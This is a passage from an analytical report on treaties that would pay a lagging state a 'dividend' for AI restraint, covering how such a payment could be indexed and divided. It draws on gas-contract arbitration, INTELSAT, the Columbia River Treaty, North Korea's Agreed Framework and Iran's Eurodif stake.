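Tying the dividend to profit makes the problem worse. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) says the company told investors it had made an adjusted profit in the third quarter. The later filing shows an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter. Much of the year's net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A partner entitled to a tenth of the profits would have received something under the adjusted definition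 and nothing under the other two. The operating result had also worsened from a gain of $974 million in the second quarter, even though revenue grew by 47%.

Capability tests miss a different part of the temptation, because a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI warns. A model built only for cyber attack or weapons design could therefore leave the index unchanged. Developers can also train for particular tests and earn scores that exaggerate a model's general ability. Under a restraint agreement, however, the payer's companies would have an incentive to score low, because every extra point would increase the payment. They could publish weak results or delay testing a strong model. Epoch AI limits such manipulation by running many tests itself and collecting others from independent organisations, but it can only test the models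 it is given.

The models that matter most for a breakout may be ones that nobody outside the company that built them can use. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The estimate was for an internal model newer than any on sale. Faster research is close to what a breakout would exploit, so such an estimate would be an excellent measure of the temptation to break out. But it depends on the company's cooperation, and no rival government could verify it without getting inside the laboratory.

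A benchmark also stops measuring progress once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, and a dividend tied to it then stops growing. METR's task-length measure reached its limit in May. In November, Artificial Analysis was writing harder tasks for a robotics test that was still a research preview, after three models had scored between 75 and 79. Epoch AI built its index to outlast individual benchmarks by linking old tests to new ones, but this causes small revisions to past scores.

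Capability measures do not work during a complete pause. The best score stops rising, so a dividend tied to the index would stay the same while the growing stock of chips increased the temptation to break the pause. Computing power is the better guide in that case, although it grows faster than the danger. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress. On that assumption, the dividend should follow the square root of computing power, and the 43 units in the table would become 21. During a slowdown, when research continues, computing power instead understates the danger because it misses every improvement in algorithms.

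A sudden breakthrough would happen too fast for any of these measures to track. In Gan's model, a leader developing at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and about 3 months to go the rest of the way. An index that both governments consult once a year could miss the second half, and even quarterly updates would record it only after it was over.

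### When gas prices left oil behind

European gas companies have already had an index fail. From the 1960s, they bought gas from the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union and Algeria under contracts that often ran for 20 years or more. There was no open market to set a gas price, so the contracts tied the price to oil products such as heating oil. Newspapers printed oil prices every day, neither party could control them, and gas competed with oil for heating homes. Oil was an ideal index except that it followed the value of gas only as long as the values of the two fuels moved together.

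By 2009, traders were buying and selling gas on open markets in north-western Europe, and a recession and new supplies of liquefied gas had pushed prices there far below the oil-linked prices in importers' contracts. Importers had to buy at the contract price and sell to customers who could get cheaper gas elsewhere. Most contracts let either side request a new price every few years and go to arbitration if talks failed, and many importers did.

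PGNiG, the Polish state-controlled gas company, asked Russia's Gazprom for a lower price in November 2014. In March 2020 a tribunal in Stockholm replaced the old oil-linked price formula with one closely tied to market prices in western Europe. It backdated the change to the original request, so Gazprom had to repay about $1.5 billion. In 2021 market prices rose to record levels, far above what PGNiG would have paid under the old formula, and that October PGNiG asked Gazprom for another reduction.

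Both formulas were reasonable when the parties or the arbitrators adopted them, but each became a burden once circumstances changed. The dispute also took more than five years. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain a pause for less than 19 months, so a partner would leave long before a correction that slow arrived. PGNiG could wait because it expected an enforceable refund, but a government that took Washington or Beijing to arbitration could not count on one.

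Arbitrators may also choose an outcome that nobody planned for. Atlantic LNG, a gas exporter in Trinidad, sold gas to a Spanish buyer at a price tied to European energy prices, but the buyer resold much of it in New England, where prices were higher. In 2008 a tribunal imposed separate prices for the two destinations, which neither company had proposed. An AI dividend tied to commercial revenue could fail in a similar way if a partner cared mainly about military uses.

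### What the remedies cost

Using several measures reduces the damage when one of them fails. The growth factors behind the table are 12.3 for revenue, 4.5 for task length, 4.3 for computing and 2.2 for the index, assuming 5% per index point. If a dividend of 10 follows their average, it rises to 58. If the payer's companies then hide half of their revenue, it drops to 43. If the dividend instead follows the median, the midpoint between the two middle values, it is 44 with or without the hidden revenue. The median is harder to manipulate because distorting a single number cannot move it far.

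A basket makes the dividend harder to predict, since each government must forecast four numbers and guess which will end up in the middle. It also offers less protection than four independent measures would, because task length and the capability index both rely on tests. They reach their limits together, and both stop rising in a pause. Epoch AI found that both also sped up in 2024, with its index rising nearly twice as fast after April and METR's task length improving 40% faster from October. Governments that planned a full halt would do better to use computing power alone or give it a heavy weight.

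Floors and caps make payments more predictable. A floor guarantees the recipient a minimum, and a cap limits what the payer might owe. Epoch AI's trend could help set them. On that trend, a record-setting model released in early December should score between 165.2 and 175.0 nine times in ten. At 5% per point, those scores correspond to dividends of 21 and 34 units, with 25 in the centre. Both treasuries could budget for that range. But a cap takes effect when AI has advanced faster than expected, so the dividend, like a fixed one, stops growing when the temptation to abandon restraint is rising fastest. A cap on each year's increase is safer than a permanent cap if the agreement carries the unpaid part over to later years.

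Scheduled reviews let the parties replace a formula that has drifted. Suppose the formula raises the dividend by 50% a year while the temptation doubles. After three years the dividend is 42% of what it should be, whereas with a yearly review it never falls below 75%. However, reviews leave both sides unsure of the terms beyond the next one. A government that expects a hostile renegotiation will put less weight on payments due after it, which weakens an indexed dividend more than a fixed one because an indexed dividend depends heavily on distant payments. The parties can limit this loss by letting each review raise or lower the dividend by no more than a quarter, but a formula that was badly wrong would then take several reviews to correct.

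An emergency trigger responds fastest but makes payments least predictable. If either side could demand new terms at any time, a payer that regretted the deal could declare an emergency to escape it. The trigger should therefore depend on events that both sides can observe, such as a score above Epoch AI's range or an inspector's discovery that a laboratory is using a much stronger model internally than the one it sells. The agreement could also raise the dividend automatically, say by half, for the 90 days in which the parties negotiate, to discourage the recipient from leaving and the payer from stalling. None of this helps if a government keeps its own breakthrough secret, because it will not trigger a review and no one else will know to.

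## Dividing the gains and changing the division later

An index can make the dividend grow at the right speed, but it does not determine how much of the agreement's gain each state should get. In the earlier example with 20 units to share, both states would have stayed in the agreement if the laggard got between 4 and 10.4 units, but the laggard would have wanted 10.4 and the other state would have wanted to give it only 4. The states also have to decide what happens if one of them becomes stronger, because a division that suits both at the signing may not suit them three years later.

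### Half of the surplus each

Economists usually start from a rule that John Nash derived in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each side gets its outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement, plus half of the surplus, which is the agreement's total value minus both outside options. Suppose a restraint agreement is worth 100 units a year to two states together, and that without it the leader would get 40 and the laggard 10. The surplus is 50, so the leader gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the laggard gets 10 + 25 = 35.

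Nash looked for a division that leaves nothing unclaimed, treats states in identical positions identically, and doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs. Only the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains meets these conditions and one more technical one. If the leader gains *a* units over its outside option, the laggard gains 50 − *a*, and the product *a*(50 − *a*) is largest when *a* is 25.

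Now suppose the laggard's outside option improves, perhaps because its chipmakers do well, while the leader's stays at 40.

| Laggard's outside option | Surplus | Leader gets | Laggard gets | Does the old 35 still beat leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 | Yes |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 | Yes |
| 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 | No |

Once the laggard has caught up, 15 of the leader's 65 units should move to it, and the leader has good reason to refuse. Until the laggard's outside option passes 35, it does better under the old terms than by leaving, so its threat to leave isn't credible. After that the threat is credible, but the leader may still offer 41 instead of 50. The leader may also doubt that the laggard has caught up, since the laggard has an incentive to exaggerate its progress to get better terms. If the leader guesses wrong, the agreement ends and each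 state gets 40, so together they lose 20 units a year.

This problem arises when one state's outside option grows faster than the other's. Growth in AI's value alone does not cause it. If every number in the original example doubled, the leader would get 130 and the laggard 70. That is the same percentage division as before, and an indexed dividend would deliver it.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued instead that an outside option matters only if it is better than what its owner would get from the deal without it. In the example, the two states would split the 100 units evenly from the start, and the laggard's progress from 10 to 40 would not change the split, because both would still prefer 50 to their outside options. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), they found that people bargaining in a laboratory came closer to this prediction than to Nash's rule.

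Their argument fits a shopper who could go to another shop but gets nothing while haggling in this one. But rival governments keep developing AI while they negotiate, so they get the payoffs of the race during the talks. Bargaining models support the 65/35 split in that situation.

### Why an expected shift can block a deal now

Political scientists have studied the same difficulty as a cause of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when both could do better by settling. One of his answers is that a state expecting to weaken cannot rely on a rising rival's promise to keep today's terms. The rival may be sincere, but nothing will prevent it from demanding more once it is stronger. The weakening state may therefore prefer to fight while it is still ahead. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining fails in this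 way when the shift in power is large and rapid.

With AI, the equivalent of fighting is racing at full speed for a lasting lead. Suppose a leader that races now permanently secures 60 units a year and leaves the laggard 10, with the other 30 lost to the expense and danger of racing. If the leader waits a year, the laggard will have caught up and a race would give each state 35, so they would divide the agreement's 100 units evenly. The leader values each year's benefits at nine tenths of the previous year's, with or without an agreement.

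Racing now is worth 600 units to the leader. Under the agreement, an even split from next year onwards is worth 450 to the leader, so it would need another 150 this year to do as well as it would by racing. The agreement produces only 100 units a year, so the leader races. Both states would do better than under a race if the leader took 70 units every year and the laggard took 30. The laggard would promise that today, but both know that next year it would ask for an even split.

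Patience makes this worse, although it made restraint easier in the repeated game. A more patient leader gives more weight to the later years, when its share will be smaller. If the leader's weight on next year is 0.75 instead of 0.9, the leader needs only 90 units in the first year, and a deal is possible.

The deal also becomes possible if the laggard catches up more slowly. With a weight of 0.9, the leader needs 100 units more than an even split would give it. The laggard can give up at most its own half, 50 units a year, and only until it has caught up. These concessions are worth 50 units if catching up takes one year, 95 if it takes two and about 136 if it takes three, so three years is enough. The leader could then take about 87 units a year for the first three years and 50 a year afterwards, and neither side would want to race.

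Measures that slow the shift therefore make the division easier to agree on. Stafford and Trager's deal goes furthest, because the leader hands over older discoveries at a rate that keeps the gap constant. Other dividends, such as chips and training methods, cause the shift themselves by strengthening the recipient for the next round of bargaining. Fearon's 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models such transfers. In the model, a state keeps making small concessions even though each one strengthens its rival, but it may fight over a single concession that changes the balance sharply. A leader could reasonably agree to an allowance of rented computing power that grows each year but refuse to hand over the weights of its best model.

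### Settling the shares before anyone has won

The two sides could instead fix the division while neither knows who will be ahead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could agree that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both would have a reason to sign, because a state would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

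The two prospects are equal on average, so the argument depends on how much a government dislikes risk. Economists measure this with a number that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average and higher for someone more cautious. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American guidelines for cost–benefit analysis use a value of 1.4. Suppose the winner of the race would get 95% of everything and the loser 5%. By the standard formula, a state with a value of 1.4 and a 20% chance of winning would prefer any guaranteed share above about 7% to racing, even though racing would give it 23% on average.

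By the same calculation, unequal rivals have plenty of room for a deal. If the leader has a 75% chance of winning, it would accept any guaranteed share above about 31%, and the laggard would accept anything above about 8%. Any division that gives the leader between about 31% and 92% is therefore better for both than racing. If neither cared about risk and the race did no damage, the only acceptable division would give the leader exactly 72.5%.

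However, the figure of 1.4 describes how people feel about their incomes, and a government may feel differently about power. A leader who thinks a fifth of the world's power is hardly better than none would rather take the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer such a government another argument, that well-managed AI could create far more wealth than a race in which the rivals sabotage each other. If cooperation tripled the total, a 35% share would be worth more than everything left after a race.

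The obvious objection is that the winner has no reason to keep its promise, because the loser has nothing left to withhold and the uncertainty about who would win, which made the promise attractive, is gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that after the development of superintelligence "there will no longer be incentive for the 'winner' to share power." They write that the two countries could make the deal "in principle at least".

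They also expect advanced AI to make promises easier to enforce, for example through systems that hold both parties to a treaty even if both later regret it. But both governments would have to trust such a system and put it in place before the race ended, and the AI needed to build it may arrive only when one government is about to win.

Both governments already have some idea who would win, because American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones. Washington would therefore give up more by accepting an even split now than it would have ten years ago. Yearly dividends depend less on the winner's goodwill than a promise to share the final prize does, because the leader pays while the laggard can still restart its programme if the leader misses a payment. The two governments could agree on the shares early, while they are still unsure who will win, and start paying immediately.

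### Shares that follow use

INTELSAT, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, changed its members' shares every year without renegotiating them. When INTELSAT began in 1964, the United States was far ahead of its partners in the technology. COMSAT, the company that represented the United States, put up 61% of the investment and held the same share of the votes. European governments expected to catch up, so they accepted these terms only temporarily. The conference to replace the terms opened in 1969 and took more than two years.

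Under INTELSAT's permanent agreements, which took effect in February 1973, each member's share of the investment equalled its share of the satellites' use. INTELSAT measured use by the charges each member had paid over the previous six months. Members whose share rose had to pay in more capital, and those whose share fell got capital back. Each member's votes were proportional to its share, up to 40% of the total. COMSAT's share had fallen to about a quarter by the early 1980s, whereas ITER's members still pay the fractions they agreed in 2006.

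The rule worked partly because INTELSAT had the billing records anyway, and because a member that exaggerated its use would have had to invest more. The leader also lost its majority gradually and got money for what it gave up, but in the bargaining example the leader has to give up 15 units and gets nothing for them.

But dividing the gains from AI restraint by each state's use of a shared AI system would work poorly. In the bargaining example, the laggard's share has to rise as its own capability improves. If shares followed use, a laggard that built better models at home would use the shared system less, so its share would fall just as it became better able to leave.

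INTELSAT's members were also mostly friendly countries. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Still, the United States, as INTELSAT's leader, tried to keep its partners from developing alternatives. In 1974 it launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, on condition that the satellite did not compete commercially with INTELSAT. Historians often say that condition made Europe more determined to build its own rocket, Ariane. A decade later, President Reagan opened the market to private American satellite companies, and in 2001 the members turned INTELSAT into a private company.

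### Half of a calculated gain

The Columbia River flows from British Columbia into the north-western United States, where it powers a series of hydroelectric dams. Under the Columbia River Treaty, signed in 1961 and in force since 1964, Canada built three dams to store water upstream. By releasing the water at agreed times, Canada reduces floods and lets the American dams generate more electricity. In return, it receives the Canadian Entitlement, which is half of the estimated increase in generation.

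Canada sold the first 30 years of this electricity to American utilities for $254 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Columbia River Treaty* (2024). In 2012 the American agencies that run the treaty estimated that the entitlement was worth $229 million to $335 million a year. American prices had risen about sevenfold since the 1960s, so the original sum, adjusted for inflation, equaled only six to eight years of the entitlement at its 2012 value. Canada needed the money early to build the dams, but a recipient can lose a lot by exchanging a share for a fixed sum.

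After the sale expired, Canada began to receive the electricity itself, and Americans increasingly objected to the formula, which calculates the extra electricity that Canadian storage would produce in theory. Since 1991, laws protecting endangered salmon have forced the American dams to release water at times that are worse for generation, and the formula doesn't account for this. American utilities argue that Canada now gets more than half of the actual benefit. The American Public Power Association's *In Support of Modernizing the Columbia River Treaty*, a resolution by publicly owned utilities, urged Washington to reduce the entitlement to match the actual gain or consider ending the power provisions.

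British Columbia, which runs the treaty for Canada, replied that the United States benefits more than Canada. It argued that Canadian storage has saved Americans billions of dollars in flood damage, that reliable flows are worth more than the entitlement, and that without the entitlement it would see no reason to continue the treaty.

The split under Nash's bargaining rule depends heavily on which benefits each side counts. The American agencies estimated that ending the treaty would raise American revenue by $180 million to $280 million a year and reduce Canada's by $220 million to $320 million. If the two low estimates go together, and the two high ones do too, the power arrangement makes the two countries only about $40 million a year better off in total. Nash's rule would give Canada half of that gain on top of what it would have without the treaty, which would mean cutting the entitlement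 by nearly nine tenths.

Canada agreed to give up much less in July 2024, when the two governments announced an agreement in principle to modernise the treaty after 18 rounds of talks. Canada's share of generating capacity would fall from 1,141 megawatts to 660, and its share of average output from 454 megawatts to 305, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *BPA Administrator briefs Council on record-high for energy demand in July* (2024). The Congressional Research Service put the initial reduction at 37%, rising to about 50% by 2033. In return, the United States would pay Canada $37.6 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to keep space in one reservoir for floodwater until 2044.

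Canada's strongest bargaining advantage was a deadline in the original treaty. The American right to assured flood protection expired in September 2024, which let Canada ask for concessions in exchange for renewing it (Bankes 2025, *The Modernization of the Columbia River Treaty*). Canada's power share had no such deadline, and either country must give ten years' notice to end it. An expiry date can therefore shift bargaining power as much as a change in either side's strength, so negotiators of an AI agreement should check whose benefits would lapse first.

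The agreement in principle also lets Canada cooperate partially in return for smaller benefits. Canada could reserve some of its storage for purposes such as protecting the environment, and its power benefits would fall by 6.5% for each million acre-feet reserved, according to the Government of British Columbia (2024). (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) If it reserved the maximum of 4 million in the first 15 years, it would lose 26% of those benefits. An AI agreement could use a similar scale, so that a state could exceed the research limits slightly by giving up part of its dividend instead of leaving.

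The two governments never finished the text of a new treaty, but in late 2024 they used diplomatic notes to bring into effect the parts that mattered most to the United States. Canada's power share fell immediately, and the United States got an option on flood storage until July 2027. Canada is still waiting for the right to reserve storage and for a further $16.6 million a year. Bankes calls the result "somewhat one-sided" and warns that the temporary terms could last.

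The Trump administration paused the talks in March 2025 (OPB, *US pauses Columbia River water-sharing negotiations with Canada amid Trump threats*, 2025). British Columbia's energy minister, Adrian Dix, stressed that Washington had not formally suspended them (My Kootenay Now, *Canadians remain ready for United States’ return to Columbia River Treaty negotiations*). The Government of British Columbia's web page *Agreement in Principle* describes the talks as paused, and they do not appear to have resumed.

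The Columbia River Treaty has survived for 60 years despite the argument over its formula for dividing the gains, so a disputed division need not end an agreement. But the United States could not quickly stop Canada from getting its share because ending the treaty takes ten years' notice, and AI rivals would not accept such a long notice period. If they revise a division, they could make each side's new benefits start on the same day so that neither ends up in Canada's position.

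### How people behave when they fall behind

Under the bargaining rule, a laggard state calculates what it could get elsewhere and leaves if that is more. A laggard might also take risks simply because it can see that it is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people choose in a simple race between two companies.

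They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. In each round, paired players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount, with more for Unsafe choices.

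Only the race's winner could lose their earnings because of Unsafe choices. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

Excluding the first round, players chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other groups. Players were not more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. A player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, also did not predict Unsafe choices, as the researchers had expected it to.

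The clearest other pattern was that players copied their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it were about twice as high, which would raise a 50% chance to between 65% and 70%. The link was statistically strong in all the main models that included it.

The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would move a 50% chance to about 57%. But a single Unsafe choice opens a gap of only half a step, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

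After rounds in which players had chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Across all situations combined, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this link was also weak. One likely reason is that people who prefer Unsafe get ahead by choosing it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from their habits. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

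The stakes were also small, the players were individuals instead of governments, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. Players could not negotiate, inspect each other or receive a dividend.

Even so, the design of the game suggests why a gap could be dangerous if the laggard receives no dividend. A player who expected to lose would get none of the prize and could not suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe did not make them worse off. A laggard without a dividend is in much the same position. If it received 35 units a year for keeping the agreement, it would have something to lose by gambling on a breakout. Nobody has tested such a payment in the experiment, although Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing ways to protect players who fall behind from the pressure to catch up through risky development.

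The findings give only modest support for worrying about the gap itself when a division leaves one side visibly behind, such as with access to models that are always six months old. They give more reason to worry about the leader's conduct. In a model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to explain the choices, when the maximum risk was 90%, the only stable strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. If laggards behave this way, a generous share may not keep them restrained once they see the leader breaking its own limits.

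## Withdrawing the dividend without making the partner dependent

A dividend gives the laggard something to lose only if the leader can withdraw it. But a leader that can withdraw it at will can also threaten to do so over disputes unrelated to AI, such as tariffs or Taiwan. That threat gives the laggard good reason to build its own supply of whatever the leader provides. Once it has that supply, losing the dividend would hardly hurt, so the threat of withdrawal no longer deters a breach.

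Suppose a state receives chips worth 10 units a year and expects its supplier to cut it off without cause for two years about once every ten years. It loses an average of 2 units a year, so it should be willing to spend up to that much each year on a domestic chip industry that would fill the gap, even with worse chips. If that industry can replace 60% of the imports, the state loses only 4 units a year during a cut-off. The supplier would then have to send two and a half times as much to deter a breach as strongly as before.

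### Terms of delivery

Negotiators can make a wrongful cut-off rarer or less painful, but most ways of doing this also soften the punishment for a real breach. The table shows the smallest first-year dividend that keeps the recipient state in the agreement. It uses the earlier worked example, in which the state's weight on next year is 0.75 and its temptation starts at 40 units.

| Delivery terms | Temptation stays at 40 | Temptation and dividend both grow 20% a year |
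|---|---|---|
| Payment at the end of each year, unless the state cheats | 10 | 4 |
| The same, with a 10% chance each year that the payer ends the deal without cause | 13 | 7.6 |
| The recipient holds a reserve worth one year's payments | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Payments continue for two years after a breach | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| The recipient can replace half of the dividend itself | 20 | 8 |

Fear of a wrongful cut-off nearly doubles the indexed dividend, while a reserve adds only a ninth to it. If the reserve halved the 10% risk of a wrongful cut-off by making cut-offs less useful as a threat, the indexed dividend could fall from 7.6 units to 6.8. A fixed dividend would have to rise from 13 to 16, because the reserve replaces a larger part of what the state stands to lose. Protecting the recipient therefore costs less when the dividend grows with AI's value.

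Instalments limit what either side can lose at one time. If the payer owes 12 units a year and pays in December, the recipient has held back for a year before it learns whether the payer will keep its word. If the payer pays in January, the recipient can take the 12 units and break out in February. Monthly payments cut either loss to 1 unit. They suit money, oil or computing time, but not a power station, which generates nothing when half built.

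Someone also has to decide whether a breach has happened. If the payer decides alone, it can invent a breach whenever it wants to stop paying, but if both sides must agree, the accused state can block the finding. As a compromise, the payer could suspend payments at once and put the money in an account controlled by a third party while a panel decides within 90 days. If the panel found no breach, the recipient would get the money plus a penalty from the payer. The payer could then respond quickly to a real breach without gaining anything from a false accusation.

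Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, if a participant complained to the UN Security Council of a serious violation, the UN's sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not stop the sanctions from returning, but Iran also had no protection against an unjustified complaint. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned the next month, and Iran, Russia and China refused to accept them as valid.

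Partial suspension lets the payer respond to small breaches it might otherwise ignore. It also gives the recipient a reason to return to full compliance, whereas a state that has lost the whole dividend has nothing more to lose by going further. The payer has to set the original dividend high enough that what remains after a suspension still outweighs the temptation to breach further. The recipient may also come to accept the reduction whenever a small breach is worth more.

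A notice period should apply only when the payer withdraws for a reason other than the recipient's breach, such as a new president who dislikes the agreement. If the payer has to keep paying for two years after giving notice, the recipient has time to find another supplier, and the payer can't threaten a sudden cutoff in unrelated disputes. A payer that wanted to leave sooner would be tempted to allege a breach, so the notice period protects the recipient only if an independent panel judges breaches.

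A second supplier protects the recipient for longer than a reserve, which runs out, but it must also refuse a state that has actually broken the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency has run a similar backup supply in Kazakhstan since 2019, storing low-enriched uranium for members whose normal supply fails for political reasons and selling it only to states in good standing with its inspectors. An AI agreement could keep computing capacity in a third country on the same terms. A stored model would be a worse reserve than stored uranium because newer models would soon surpass it.

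### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In 1994 the United States offered North Korea a dividend of two nuclear reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil. It could deliver only the oil in instalments. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its small plutonium-producing reactor and the plant that separated plutonium from the spent fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. According to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the reactors were due to be completed in 2003, and North Korea would get 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was ready.

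In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised the North Korean leader that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange all this. But the money had to come from Congress and from other governments. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to collect it. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for almost all of the reactors, which were estimated to cost $4.6 billion, and the United States took responsibility for the oil.

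Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told Congress that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year and other countries to pay the rest of the oil bill, but few of them did. By July 1998, almost three-quarters of the way through the delivery year, KEDO was at least $38 million in debt and had delivered only 152,000 of the 500,000 tons due, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998). North Korea began maintenance work at the frozen plutonium plant and warned that the consequences of further "empty words" would be "unpredictably serious". North Korea had caused some of the delays itself, and the Arms Control Association suggested that this might explain its mild public reaction when KEDO missed one October deadline.

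Washington had promised oil by the ton rather than a sum of money, so keeping the promise cost more when the oil price rose. After prices climbed in 1999, KEDO needed another $18.1 million from the United States to complete that year's deliveries and begin the next year's. Manyin and Nikitin (2008) calculated for Congress in *Assistance to North Korea* that American spending on KEDO reached $90.5 million in 2002. Paying the dividend in oil protected North Korea from higher prices, as an indexed dividend would, but Congress still had to approve the money each year.

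North Korea responded to the irregular deliveries by building a reserve. By June 1999 it had about 110,000 tons in storage, nearly three months' supply, according to *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework* (Jones 1999). The reserve also made the oil harder to trace, because KEDO metered the seven plants that burned the oil but did not monitor the storage tanks or the trains that carried it. Power cuts often disabled the meters as well. American officials saw some evidence that North Korea had diverted about 5% of the oil to other uses. Jones also cites an estimate that the promised oil equalled 45% of the country's needs for that fuel in 1996, so a complete cut-off would have hurt.

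The reactors fell even further behind. Workers were still preparing the site in 1998, and a year later the two sides had not settled a delivery schedule. The delay removed most of the reactors' value as a deterrent. If North Korea discounted future benefits by a quarter each year and valued the reactors at what they cost, a delivery in 2003 was worth about $345 million to it in 1994. The oil it would receive until then was worth around $215 million. If it expected the reactors five years late, their value fell to about $80 million, so the cheaper oil gave it more reason to comply than the reactors did.

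In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb. KEDO's board consisted of the governments that were paying, namely the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. On 14 November the board called the programme "a clear and serious violation" and suspended oil deliveries from December (KEDO, 2002). *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) reported that the board let a tanker already at sea deliver its 47,000 tons.

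A week later the North Korean Foreign Ministry's *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002) called the board's decision a "wanton violation" of the Framework. No neutral body ruled on either accusation. Over the next few months North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suspending the oil in response to the uranium programme therefore ended the plutonium freeze as well. It is unclear whether punctual deliveries would have prevented the uranium programme. North Korea's leaders may always have wanted a second route to a bomb, but the delays gave them less to lose by pursuing one.

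After cutting off the oil, the board could still bargain with the reactors. The Bush administration wanted to cancel them, but South Korea pointed to the money it had already spent and wanted to keep them available for a new settlement. Arms Control Today's *KEDO Suspends Construction of Nuclear Reactors* describes the resulting one-year suspension, which began in December 2003, as a compromise. According to KEDO, the board renewed the suspension for another year, the last workers left in January 2006, and the project ended that May. The suspended reactors held little appeal for North Korea, which had waited nine years for them and was running its own reactor again.

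The next attempt tied each delivery to a step by North Korea. Under a February 2007 plan, North Korea would get 50,000 tons of oil for shutting down its main nuclear facilities, and up to 950,000 tons more, or the equivalent in other aid, for disabling them and declaring its nuclear programmes. The United States, China, Russia, South Korea and Japan would each supply a fifth. By December 2008 North Korea had received almost 600,000 tons' worth. The disabling was still under way, but talks had stalled over how to verify the declaration.

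Sending the oil in instalments limited what the suppliers lost. But the United States had already sent its full share of 200,000 tons, so it had none left to withhold. In 2009 North Korea left the talks and tested its second nuclear bomb. A dividend that ends when the recipient completes a list of steps stops deterring a breach once the recipient has been paid, so a restraint agreement needs payments with no final instalment.

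### Iran's share of Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its supply of reactor fuel by becoming a part-owner of the supplier. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium in France and sell it to its owners as reactor fuel. The partners would get the fuel without learning how to make it, much as a state might own part of an AI data centre in the leader's territory without access to the model weights.

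In 1974 the Shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the Eurodif enrichment plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Iran was thus the first to withdraw, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to it.

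Iran then demanded the loan back with interest, and French companies demanded compensation for the contracts Iran had cancelled. In *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1982), a French court considered whether the companies could freeze the repayments due to Iran. France made a partial repayment of $330 million under a late 1986 agreement to send the dispute to international arbitration, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*.

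France and Iran were close to a settlement in July 1991 when Iran's foreign minister unexpectedly asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. Iran had become interested in nuclear power again and wanted the fuel it had paid towards. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

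Iran and France settled at the end of 1991, and the settlement gave Iran no uranium. Iran got $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and the French companies got compensation, partly from an export insurer. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so Iran recovered only about three-fifths of the loan's original purchasing power. Iran also kept 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif, so it indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif.

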